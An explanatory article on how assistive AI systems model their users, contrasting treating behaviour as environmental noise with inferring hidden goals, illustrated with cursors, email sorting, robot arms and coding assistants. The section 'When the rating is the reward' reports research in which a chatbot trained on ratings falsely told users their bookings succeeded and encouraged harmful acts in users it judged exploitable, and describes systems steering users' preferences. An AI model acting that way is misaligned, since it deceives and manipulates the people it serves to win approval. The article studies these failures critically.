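# How an assistant AI should model the human it serves: behaviour as noise or as evidence of hidden preferences

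## What does it mean to treat a person's behaviour as noise or as evidence?

In human–computer interaction, an assistant is a system that acts alongside a person and for that person's benefit. Examples include autocorrect, recommendation engines, robot arms that help someone reach for a cup, and AI agents that sort an inbox. In each case, the person knows what they want, but the assistant can only observe their behaviour. That behaviour is untidy because people hesitate, change course and hit the wrong key.

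The designer has to decide how the assistant should interpret the person's actions. One option is to treat them as random variation in the assistant's surroundings, much as a delivery planner treats traffic. The other is to treat each action as evidence of something the assistant can't observe, such as the person's goal or a false belief the person holds. Both options fit a mathematical model in which the assistant is the only decision maker, but they lead it to learn different things from the same actions, and so to act differently.

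### One turn of interaction

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, break the exchange between person and assistant into turns. The world starts in some state s. The person takes an action a, which moves the world to s′. Then the assistant takes its own action a′, and the world ends up in s″:

s → a → s′ → a′ → s″

In an email program, s might be an inbox with forty unread messages. The person opens one from their boss (a), and the assistant moves three others from the same thread to the top (a′).

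The standard tool for choosing a′ is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores outcomes (for example, minus one point for every keystroke the person has to make). A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

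In an MDP the assistant observes the whole state, but in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden and the assistant gets only observations that depend on it. The assistant keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The latest observation alone is no longer enough to act on. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that the entire history of a session can hold evidence about what the person wants.

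The last ingredient is a user model, which gives the probability P(a | s, θ) that the person takes action a in state s, given latent parameters θ. These are whatever parameters the designer thinks matter, such as a goal, a belief, a bias or a taste.

### Averaging the person out, or keeping a parameter in

Suppose the designer treats the person as part of the scenery. The assistant then has no use for the reason behind a. It needs only to know where the world tends to end up, and the person's action drops out of the model by summation:

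T(s″ | s, a′) = Σₐ P(a | s) × P(s″ | s, a, a′)

The sum covers everything the person might do in state s and weights each outcome by how often the person does it. The result is an ordinary MDP with some unpredictable transitions. Gori and colleagues describe the user in this model as "absorbed in the world", and an assistant can learn T by trial and error without representing a person at all. Fern and colleagues do the same calculation but begin each step with the assistant's move, so the sum covers the person's reply. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, use the same sum for any agent that shares its surroundings with others, such as a self-driving car on a busy road. They write that the others' behaviour enters the transition function "as noises".

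The alternative is to leave θ in the state, hidden, and let each of the person's actions shift the belief:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

The new belief in a value of θ is proportional to the old belief times P(a | θ), the probability that a person with that θ would have acted this way. (This probability also depends on the state s, which the formula omits for brevity.) The inference is therefore only as good as P(a | θ). Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call this kind of model a forward model because it predicts behaviour from goals and beliefs, and they call the reverse inference an inverse model. They also report that engineers often ask them for the latest model of human behaviour to plug into a control system, but no such ready-made model exists.

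The two constructions are more similar than their formulas suggest. If the assistant knew θ, it could average over the person's actions using P(a | s, θ), which would leave an ordinary MDP. Fern and colleagues build their hidden-goal MDP this way, as a set of MDPs with the same states, one for each goal the person might have. Each session takes place in one of these MDPs, and the assistant cannot observe which. The person does not have to be good at the task, because the policy that represents them "need not be optimal in any sense".

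Zhu and Lin describe an intermediate approach, in which an agent updates its belief about the others after every move but plans each time as though that belief will never change again. It averages over the current belief, solves the resulting MDP, acts, and repeats. This takes less computation than solving the POMDP, but when planning, the agent ignores the value of any information its actions would reveal.

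All of these are single-agent decision models once the assistant is running. Gori and colleagues argue for designing with two decision makers, because people also adapt to their assistants, but they still expect the deployed assistant to use a single-agent model. They think the design stage determines whether that model still includes the person's hidden goals.

### Two targets and an unsteady hand

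Gori and colleagues consider a cursor that moves along a line. The person has a target in mind and presses left or right, while the assistant sets the gain, which is how far the cursor travels per press. The person presses towards the target with probability 1 − ε and away from it with probability ε. Because this person is simulated, the researchers can reason about the true goal.

Take just two targets, one at each end and equally likely beforehand, and set ε at 10%. The person presses right. That press had probability 0.9 if the right-hand target is the goal and 0.1 if it is not, so Bayes' rule gives

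(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

Each further press to the right multiplies the odds by nine, so they are 9 to 1 after one press, 81 to 1 after two and 729 to 1 after three. A press to the left divides the odds by nine, so the sequence right, left, right gives the same odds as a single press to the right.

| Presses to the right so far | Belief in the right-hand target | Forecast that the next press is right, goal inferred | Same forecast, user absorbed |
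|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.899 | 0.50 |

The forecasts that use an inferred goal rise towards 0.90 but do not exceed it. Inference removes the uncertainty about the goal, which was most of the total, but not the uncertainty caused by slips. This is what Gori and colleagues mean when they write that some of the variability can be "modeled away".

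The column for the absorbed user assumes a state that records only that the cursor is somewhere between the two targets. Over many sessions half the presses go each way, so the assistant treats each press as a coin toss, even after three presses to the right. The state doesn't change from press to press, and the assistant applies the same gain throughout. By contrast, BIGPoint, the goal-inferring assistant in the same example, recomputes the gain after each press to reduce its expected uncertainty about the target as much as it can.

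The coin toss does depend on what the designer put into the state. Suppose every session started with the cursor at the midpoint and the gain was constant. The cursor's position would then record how many more presses had gone right than left, and a large enough table of averages by position would reproduce the 0.82 and the 0.890 without θ. So averaging a person out loses only the information in their actions that the state doesn't record. Ordinary mouse acceleration is somewhat similar, because most mainstream operating systems set the gain by a fixed function of the user's own movement, without estimating where the hand is heading.

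A version of the goal-inferring scheme has also been tested with real users. In *BIGnav*, Liu, d'Oliveira and colleagues (2017) applied it to maps, treating pan and zoom commands as evidence of the intended destination, θ. They measured P(a | θ) instead of guessing it. In a calibration session with 16 people, 90% of panning commands, 95% of zooming commands and all clicks were correct. In the main experiment, again with 16 participants, people were on average 24.1% faster with BIGnav than with ordinary pan and zoom. For the most distant targets, they were 35.8% faster and needed 5.8 commands instead of 34.5.

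BIGnav was slower for the nearest targets. The target was often already on the screen, but the system had not yet identified it and moved the view away to gather more information. Some participants got frustrated and began to issue arbitrary commands, which the system would have kept treating as 90% reliable. The headline figure doesn't show how much inferring the target helps by itself, because BIGnav also picks each view to be as informative as possible and the experiment had no condition with the inference alone. Still, the result is decent evidence that a crude but measured user model can help a lot on a narrow task.

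### Three things people call noise

Researchers in this area use "noise" to mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. Applying each meaning to the same example helps to tell them apart: a person who wants the right-hand target presses left by mistake.

An assistant with an absorbed user treats that press as another coin toss. The randomness is in the transition probabilities of the assistant's world, and most of it doesn't come from the person. Even if ε were zero, so that nobody ever hit the wrong key, the forecast would still be 50/50, because the assistant is averaging over sessions in which people wanted different things.

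An assistant that infers the goal treats the same press as choice noise, which is part of the user model's assumption about how this person chooses. That assumption determines how strongly each press counts as evidence. If ε is raised to 30%, three presses to the right bring the belief to only 0.93, and at 50% they don't change it at all. A flat slip rate is about the simplest form of choice noise. The Boltzmann-rational model, a common alternative, makes serious errors less likely than minor ones.

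Label noise arises when someone records human judgements for later use. Suppose a company logs the first press of each session as the target the person wanted, and trains a model on the log. If someone pressed the wrong target by accident, the data set now contains a wrong label. The same happens when a rater comparing two chatbot answers accidentally clicks the worse one. Calling these errors label noise assumes that they are random and carry no information about the people who made them, which is a much stronger claim than that errors happen.

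A model that includes the person's goal still needs choice noise. Suppose the noise ε is zero and the person presses right and then left. The first press rules out the left-hand target and the second rules out the right-hand one, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Models with latent parameters therefore nearly always keep a random term for whatever the parameters do not explain. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), which deals with robots that help a person steer, is typical. It treats the goal as hidden and the user as "stochastically optimizing an MDP", which means heading for the goal with some random deviation.

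Designers therefore disagree about which parts of behaviour should get a parameter. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant gives advice that the person is free to ignore, and its model has hidden parameters for both the person's biases and what the person wants. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates the user's current beliefs and cognitive limits, such as a bound on memory. Both assistants can use errors as evidence of these biases, beliefs or limits, whereas a model with parameters only for goals would treat the errors as random.

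Each addition changes what the assistant can infer from a keystroke. In the two-target example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the person has mixed up the two sides and is pressing towards the wrong one. Under the original model, three presses to the left reduce the probability of the right-hand target to 0.0014. With the mix-up as a second hidden parameter, the probability is about 0.05, and it is still about 0.05 after three hundred presses. An assistant that treats mix-ups as choice noise will therefore be far too confident that the person wants the left-hand target. If it gives mix-ups their own parameter, it will have to resolve the remaining uncertainty some other way, for instance by asking.

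### Where the two treatments come from

Software developers have long tried to infer users' goals from their clicks. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) described Bayesian models that tracked a user's changing goals from actions and queries. Prototypes from the project were the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97. In a 2007 conference paper, Fern and colleagues published an early version of their model, with the user's unobserved goals as the hidden state of a POMDP. In machine learning, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) look for the reward function that would make some observed behaviour optimal. Gori and colleagues note that such a function exists for any behaviour, so the hard part is to single one out.

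Economists faced a version of this question about consumers. Traditional consumer theory described a representative buyer. When the data departed from the theory, economists put the difference in an error term and blamed bad measurement. The theory didn't explain why real purchases varied around the average. Random-utility models do explain it. They assume that each person picks the option they value most, but that the economist observes only some of what determines that value, so the choices look random. Developers of language models still use the two-option version, called the Bradley–Terry model, when they use people's comparisons of outputs to train a reward model to score them.

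## What does an assistant learn when the person is just part of its environment?

An assistant with an absorbed user learns the way any reinforcement learner does, by trying actions and keeping score. In some state s it takes an action a′. The world moves on, with whatever the person does mixed in, and a reward r arrives. The assistant stores an estimate Q(s, a′) of the reward that this action brings in this state, and after each try it moves the estimate a little towards what just happened:

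Q(s, a′) ← Q(s, a′) + η × (r − Q(s, a′))

Here η is a small step size such as 0.05. When actions have delayed effects, the update also includes the value of the next state. After enough tries, Q is close to the average reward across everyone who has used the system, and the assistant picks the action with the highest Q. Q doesn't record why an action works or for whom.

### One newsletter, two kinds of reader

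Suppose a newsletter arrives in the email program. Half the users want newsletters out of sight, and the other half want to read them first. The assistant can archive the newsletter, pin it to the top of the inbox, or move it to a "Later" folder, which everyone finds mildly useful.

| Assistant's action | Reward from people who clear newsletters away | Reward from people who read them first | Average |
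|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Pin to the top | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Move to "Later" | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The assistant learns to move every newsletter to "Later". This earns an average of 1 per message, whereas giving each person what they want would earn 10. More data won't help, because an assistant that can't tell its users apart can't average more than 1.

If 60% of users clear newsletters away, archiving averages +2, so the assistant archives everyone's newsletters and the other 40% lose 10 every time. The assistant switches to archiving at 55%. In the original half-and-half case, archiving has the same average score as an action nobody cares about, so the averages don't show that there are two groups.

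### A moving target and misplaced credit

The averages also go out of date. Gori and colleagues point out that the assistant's transition function stays the same only as long as people behave the same way. When their behaviour changes, a learning algorithm loses its usual guarantees of converging on the best policy.

Suppose 70% of users clear newsletters away, and the assistant has archived 1,000 of them and estimated the value of archiving at +4 by taking a plain average. Then tastes shift and the share drops to 30%. Archiving is now worth −4, but the old data keep the estimate high, and the assistant archives about 600 more newsletters before "Later" looks better. A bigger step size shortens the delay but makes the estimates jumpy. With η at 0.5, one unhappy user moves the estimate from +4 to −3. A model with a hidden goal has a similar problem if it assumes a fixed user model.

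Gori and colleagues describe a second difficulty, the credit assignment problem. An assistant's choices may look good only because the user is doing most of the work, or has learned to expect bad choices and guard against them. For example, an assistant might wrongly archive 10 of every 100 urgent messages while its user, who has learned to check the archive each evening, rescues 9 of them. If the reward counts missed urgent messages, this assistant scores one miss per hundred. A better assistant that misfiles only 2, and whose user has therefore stopped checking, scores two misses and looks twice as bad. The first user spends time on the evening checks, but the reward reflects that time only if the designer thought to include it.

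### Intent can arrive through the inputs

As in the cursor example, a fuller state can recover information lost by averaging. Suppose the newsletter assistant's state also includes whether this person opened the previous newsletter, and that readers open 90% of their newsletters while clearers open 10%. Nine in ten people who opened the last one are readers, so pinning now averages +8 for this group, and archiving averages +8 for everyone else. The assistant finds both facts by the same trial and error as before, without the designer having to specify that two kinds of people exist, and its average reward rises from 1 to 8.

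In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) gave an early demonstration of this with real people. They built a copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player can see the flags. The copilot receives the lander's position, speed and tilt along with the player's current key presses, and it learns from rewards for steady flight and for landing at the right site. It has no list of candidate sites and no user model. At each moment it rules out actions whose estimated value is too far below that of the best one, then carries out the remaining action closest to what the player pressed.

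The copilot landed successfully 2.6% of the time when it flew alone with no information about the site. A simulated pilot that was given the site but reacted slowly managed 15% alone. Together they managed 28.7%, and crashes fell from 75% to 18.6%. All 12 human players in the study landed more often and crashed less with the copilot than without it, though the researchers had strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard for people. Four more people flew a real quadrotor, whose copilot was given the location of the landing pad but not which object the person wanted the camera to face. They also did better with help, but Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because only four people took part.

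It isn't clear how much of the copilot's help comes from decoding the pilot's intent. The researchers also trained copilots with one simulated pilot and tested them with another. With the slow pilot, a copilot trained without any pilot landed 29% of the time, and one trained with the slow pilot landed 31% of the time. So the copilot probably helped the slow pilot mostly by steadying the flight, while the pilot's own key presses supplied the direction.

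Another simulated pilot fired the side thrusters towards the site and never touched the main engine, so its copilot had to treat the key presses as a signal. The pair landed 46% of the time when they had trained together. With a copilot that had trained on the slow pilot, the same pilot never landed. In such a case, the copilot learns something like a private code shared with one kind of user, which stops working when the user changes.

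When the researchers could supply the set of possible landing sites and a roughly correct user model, using Bayesian inference to work out the site explicitly worked better than giving the learner raw key presses. This counts against leaving everything to the learner, at least when someone has a decent user model.

On Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a copilot that used only the current key presses worked better than one with memory, although they had expected memory to help because past key presses also carry information about intent. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gave a Lunar Lander copilot the player's last 20 actions. The copilot raised a slow simulated pilot's landing rate from 11.9% alone to 38.4%, but it lowered the rate from 11.6% to 8.5% for a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time. A history of inputs makes it possible to decode the pilot's intent, but a copilot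 trained by trial and error may not learn to do so.

### When the rating is the reward

Language models have a much richer history to draw on because their input includes the whole conversation. This makes implicit decoding far more powerful, and its effect on the user depends on the reward.

Suppose the reward is the user's rating. The assistant can raise it by doing a better job, or by changing the person or what the person knows so that the same job gets a higher rating. A single-agent model that includes the user as part of the environment doesn't distinguish between the two. The person's reaction is just another transition in the environment, and the assistant learns to bring about transitions that lead to reward.

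Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been safety-trained. They trained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models simulating the users. The conversations covered therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

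In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded. In the therapy chats, it encouraged drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted approval. Before training, it was almost entirely well behaved in these settings, but the harmful replies appeared within a few rounds.

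All the users in those runs gave ratings that a chatbot could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers reran the therapy chats with a mixed population, in which most users gave good ratings only to appropriate advice. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to identify them from background details in the conversation and gave harmful encouragement only to them. These users' profiles hinted that they were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed the hint. Like the newsletter assistant, the model learned to infer the user's type from its inputs and do whatever that type rewards.

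The obvious fixes had limited success. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, had little effect on the therapy chats. Filtering out conversations that a second model judged harmful stopped the false booking reports, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and in the 2% condition the differences from the original model disappeared.

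The experiment used small models from 2024, although Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The users were simulated, and the conversations were only one or two turns long. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can produce flattery and deception aimed at particular people, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot can change what people want over months.

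For that, there is an argument with a worked example. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing him one costs the system 100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. Over H steps the total comes to

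−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

which is positive for any horizon longer than two steps. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore always convert him, although the original Bob would want it never to show him such material. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly have this objective.

Carroll and colleagues, though, model Bob's state of mind as a parameter θ that the assistant's actions can change, rather than absorbing him into the environment. So giving the person latent parameters doesn't prevent steering, and may well make it easier to plan. An assistant whose model holds θ fixed can't plan to change it, but if it also learns from live ratings, training will still reinforce any change in the user that happens to raise those ratings.

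The reward has to change, and Carroll and colleagues show that this is hard. If everything is scored by the user's initial preferences, and the user starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep feeding them conspiracy theories forever and treat any change of heart as irrelevant. They compare eight ways to define the objective and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it would have the assistant do nothing in many settings. Having the system optimise over a shorter period helps only partly.

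### Helping without knowing what for

There is a way to leave out both the ratings and the goal, which is to reward the assistant for widening what the person can do. The usual measure is empowerment, the amount of influence that a person's actions have on what happens next. In information theory this is the mutual information between the action a and a future state s⁺:

I(a; s⁺) = H(s⁺) − H(s⁺ | a)

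H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. If the future is uncertain in general but predictable once the person's action is known, then the person has a lot of control. (Strictly, empowerment is the highest value this can reach over all the ways the person might choose actions.)

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates doors. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. If every door is shut, the person's choices make no difference and empowerment is zero. Opening two doors to different places the person can reach gives one bit. Opening the rest adds nothing, because empowerment here depends on how many places the person can reach, not how many doors are open. The robot doesn't need information about where the person is going.

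Their formal model treats the user entirely as part of the environment and adds empowerment to the reward as a bonus. They compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where blocks hem in a simulated person and the assistant can push the blocks away. With the person boxed in at the centre, goal inference succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps on average, when it had two candidate goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal, and to 55% when neither of two candidates was the true goal. Empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average.

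The failures happened because the goal-inferring assistant sometimes pushed a block on to the real goal. The person then stopped next to it and waited, so the assistant got no further evidence and both stayed stuck.

Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, using a cruder stand-in for empowerment, which measured how widely the lander's final positions spread out after random moves. Both copilots had the memory of 20 actions. People landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that got the bonus. The bonus led the copilot to stabilise the craft, which is plausibly what most players needed. When the researchers set the bonus too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept many positions within reach but prevented the craft from landing.

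Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, ask when empowerment helps people get what they want. They measure "effective" empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour in place of the best possible behaviour, and they prove that

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, e is the usual constant (about 2.718), and J is the reward the person obtains, averaged over all the goals they might have. The proof assumes a Boltzmann-rational person, whose rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow value. For a given β, more empowerment raises the lower bound on the average reward. The theorem also assumes a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and a person whose possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which is unrealistic. Because the bound applies to an average, the assistant could help with most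 goals while blocking the one that this person has.

In one kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, their assistant scored 91.3 with a simulated partner that imitated human play. An assistant that inferred rewards scored 39.2, and one that made random moves scored 69.3. Losing to random moves suggests that reward inference was poorly implemented for this kitchen, so the comparison is weak evidence about reward inference in general. The 22-point lead over random moves is a more useful measure of how well their assistant did.

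*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes the most practical version so far, a coding assistant. Programmers often complain that an assistant guesses too far ahead and they have to repair the guess, so the researchers trained this one to complete only what is predictable and then stop. For each training example, they took the longest stretch of code whose total probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold. Writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well type it. Where the code becomes hard to predict, there is probably a decision to make, and the programmer should make it.

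In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one that capped its suggestions at 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But it also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the untrained assistant. The gain seems to come from fewer interruptions, which fits the aim. People ranked its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which is compatible with chance in a group of 18.

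Each participant worked on one of two competition-style problems, and Ellis and colleagues leave ordinary software for later work. Unpredictable text also isn't always important, since a variable name can be hard to guess and make no difference to the program. The method still models the user, because it depends on predicting what the programmer will type next, and leaves out only the goal behind the typing.

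Some goals also involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might work against them, and its model would contain no hidden goal that could reveal the conflict. Empowering the user can also reduce other people's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a bystander whose actions lead to many different futures when the assistant does nothing, but to the same one once the assistant has learned to empower its own user.

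## How does an assistant act when the person's goal is a hidden parameter?

Empowerment leaves the person's goal out of the model. To include it, the designer has to supply a list of goals the person might have and a user model that covers each of them. The assistant can then help the person with what they want now, even when that means giving up options.

The standard formal model is an assistant POMDP, in which the person's goal, θ, is the hidden part of the state and the person's actions are the observations. In the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues, the person picks one goal from a finite list at the start of a session and keeps it until the end. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. The reward depends on both their actions, so the assistant gains whenever it saves the person a step.

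The assistant updates its belief after each of the person's actions, as in the cursor example, but not after its own, which give it no information about what the person wants. Given this belief, an optimal assistant would choose the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it might learn later in the session.

### Why a short-sighted rule can come close

Planning for everything the person might do takes a lot of computation. If the person has five possible actions per turn, a session of 20 turns can unfold in about 95 trillion ways, and each may leave the assistant with a different belief. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) proves that planning in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody has found a fast method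 for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even when the world itself is fully predictable, because the person's choices are the only source of randomness used in the proof.

However, the proof assumes an unusual person, whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goal until the session ends, when it is too late to help. Real people usually reveal something about their goal early on; for example, someone who opens the "Taxes" folder is probably not looking for holiday photos.

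Fern and Tadepalli therefore study a narrower problem, the helper-action MDP. On each turn the assistant offers to do one thing, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. If the person considers it a good step towards their goal, they accept and the assistant scores a point. Otherwise they ignore it without penalty and do something else. Planning optimally is still PSPACE-complete in general, but a simple rule does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far and offers the step that suits the largest share of them, weighting each goal by its initial probability.

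Every refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered step suited half or more of it, the refusal rules all of those goals out. If it suited less than half, then the step the person took instead can't suit a larger share, because the assistant would have offered that step, so more than half goes again. After n refusals at most 1/2ⁿ of the original probability is left, and the true goal has to fit inside it:

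n ≤ log₂(1 / P(θ))

With 226 equally likely folders, the limit is 7.8, so the person refuses at most seven suggestions, however long the session lasts. The average number of refusals across goals is at most the entropy of the initial belief. No assistant can do much better in every case, because Fern and Tadepalli construct cases in which even the best assistant averages ½ log₂ n refusals, where n is the number of goals.

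The guarantee holds only if the person can ignore the help without any downside and never makes a mistake. The rule permanently removes goals from the list, so one accidental click could remove the folder the person wants.

### Doors, recipes and folders

For the general problem, Fern and colleagues use a different short-sighted rule with no such guarantee. For each goal, the assistant works out Q(s, a′ | θ), the value of its action a′ if it knew that the goal was θ. It then averages these values over its belief and takes the action with the highest average:

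Q(s, a′) = Σ P(θ) × Q(s, a′ | θ)

The sum runs over the possible goals. The user model starts out Boltzmann-rational, on the assumption that people rarely make big mistakes on simple but tedious tasks. The assistant can adjust the model after each session to fit the person's habits, such as always taking the left-hand route when two are equally short.

Twelve computer science students tried the assistant in two small games. In the first, the player crosses a grid to fetch an item such as wood, food or gold. The player has to open a door at every step, and the assistant opens one door per turn. The better of two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions by 55% compared with an ideal player who had no help. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%. Inferring the goal therefore closed a little over half the gap between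 those two results. The reduction was still around 50% when players took roundabout routes.

The second game was a kitchen with eight recipes. One version of the assistant saved the player 64% of their actions, and the other saved 54%. The 54% version tended to wait until one recipe seemed much more likely than the rest, while the other was more willing to step in early.

Planning further ahead helped only a little. With simulated players in the door game, planning three turns ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, it made no significant difference.

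Fern and colleagues also replayed a log of 810 requests to open or save a file, spread over 226 folders, with a simulated user who navigated almost perfectly. With an existing predictor that suggested three folders only once, the user needed 1.37 clicks per request. Considering every folder, including ones the user had never opened, reduced this to 1.32. Revising the suggestions whenever the user ignored them, which treats a refusal as evidence, reduced it further to 1.23. This last gain was small, and the one-time predictor had already achieved most of the improvement over the Windows default, which took 2.6 clicks.

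### Moving before the goal is clear

The kitchen result points to a common weakness in assistive robots. Many predict the person's goal first and help only once they are confident. In cluttered scenes, reaching that confidence can take most of the task. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) measured this delay in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, using a robot arm that people steered by joystick to spear a bite of food. A predict-then-act assistant took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped for only 31% of the time.

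The alternative is the averaging rule from the previous section, which values each movement under every goal and weights those values by how likely each goal is. Roboticists call this hindsight optimisation, because it calculates each value as if the goal were already known. Suppose two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, and the assistant believes the person is equally likely to want either. A predict-then-act arm with a 90% threshold stays where it is. An arm that averages over both goals moves forward, since that shortens the path to either cup. If it is already midway between the cups, the values of moving left and right cancel out, and it waits for the person to use the joystick.

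Only joystick input counts as evidence of the person's goal in this scheme, as in the earlier *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. If the arm's own movement counted too, drifting towards a cup would raise its confidence that the person wants that cup, which would make it drift further. The arm plans as if the person were about to let go and it would finish the job alone. This assumption is false, but it allows errors in the user model to distort the belief about the goal without also distorting the plan.

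In a first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics picked up three objects. They were faster with hindsight optimisation than with predict-then-act, and moved the joystick less. However, they felt less in control and slightly preferred predict-then-act, though that preference could be chance. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". In a harder feeding task, 23 recruits speared the intended bite more often with hindsight optimisation than with either predict-then-act or plain steering, and this time they preferred hindsight optimisation, probably because people will give up some control when steering by hand is hard enough. All the recruits were able-bodied, but the intended users of such robot arms are disabled people who can often operate only a simple joystick.

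In a third experiment, a person and a robot wrapped gifts together, and the robot had to avoid reaching for the same box as the person. Hindsight optimisation reduced idle time and collisions. Its effect on total time was mixed, because a predict-then-act robot can switch to a faster motion planner once it assigns one goal a high probability.

The user model assumes that people steer as though they had no help, but some participants didn't. One let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object, so the lack of a nudge could mean that the arm was on course.

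### What a question is worth

Hindsight optimisation assumes that the goal will be clear by the next turn. This assumption is fairly harmless when the person is steering all the time, but it is a bad one for an assistant that could ask what the goal is.

Suppose an email assistant has to archive a newsletter or pin it to the top, and gives a probability of 0.7 that this person wants it archived. The right action is worth 10, the wrong one −10, and a question costs the person 1. Archiving straight away is worth

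0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

If the person's answers are completely reliable, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If they are right 90% of the time, the assistant does best to follow the answer, which leads to the right action 90% of the time:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) − 1 = 7

If the person answers at random, the belief stays at 0.7 whatever the reply. The assistant archives the newsletter anyway, and the wasted question reduces its expected payoff to 3.

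| How often answers are right | Chance of the right action after asking | Value of asking | Value of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 7 | 4 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 3 | 4 |

An assistant that treats answers as noise is always in the bottom row, so it never asks. If the person's answers are reliable, it gives up 5 points each time. The opposite mistake also loses 5 points in this example. An assistant that puts 90% trust in coin-flip answers follows them, takes the right action half the time, and ends up with −1 instead of 4.

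Asking breaks even at 75%. Up to 70%, no answer would change what the assistant does, so asking would be useless even if it didn't interrupt the person. Between 70% and 75%, the answer can change the decision but isn't worth the interruption.

In this example, hindsight optimisation makes the assistant wait when it should ask. The method assigns a value of 10 to doing nothing for one turn, because it assumes the goal will be known by then without the assistant having to ask. If the person does nothing more, the assistant waits forever.

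### Learning the goal while pursuing it

The example has one question and one decision, but in longer tasks the assistant also has to choose when to ask. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) see this choice as the main advantage of an assistant POMDP over reward learning. A reward learning system first gathers feedback to work out what the person wants, then optimises for what it has learned. This is equivalent to a restricted assistance problem in which all the communication comes at the start.

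Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is out of the house, and it doesn't know which filling they want. A system that must finish learning before it acts has to wait or guess. An assistant that plans its learning and acting together can make the crust, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when the person comes home. Hindsight optimisation might also start with the crust, but it wouldn't plan to ask.

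The robot may also find worms in the apples and not know whether the person would want those apples in the compost. If this happens in one pie out of five, asking in advance means one question per pie, while asking only when it finds worms means an average of 0.2 questions per pie. A system with a separate learning phase must either ask every time or act without the answer. An assistant that keeps learning can also use what the person does in the kitchen. If they get out the cherries, it may not need to ask.

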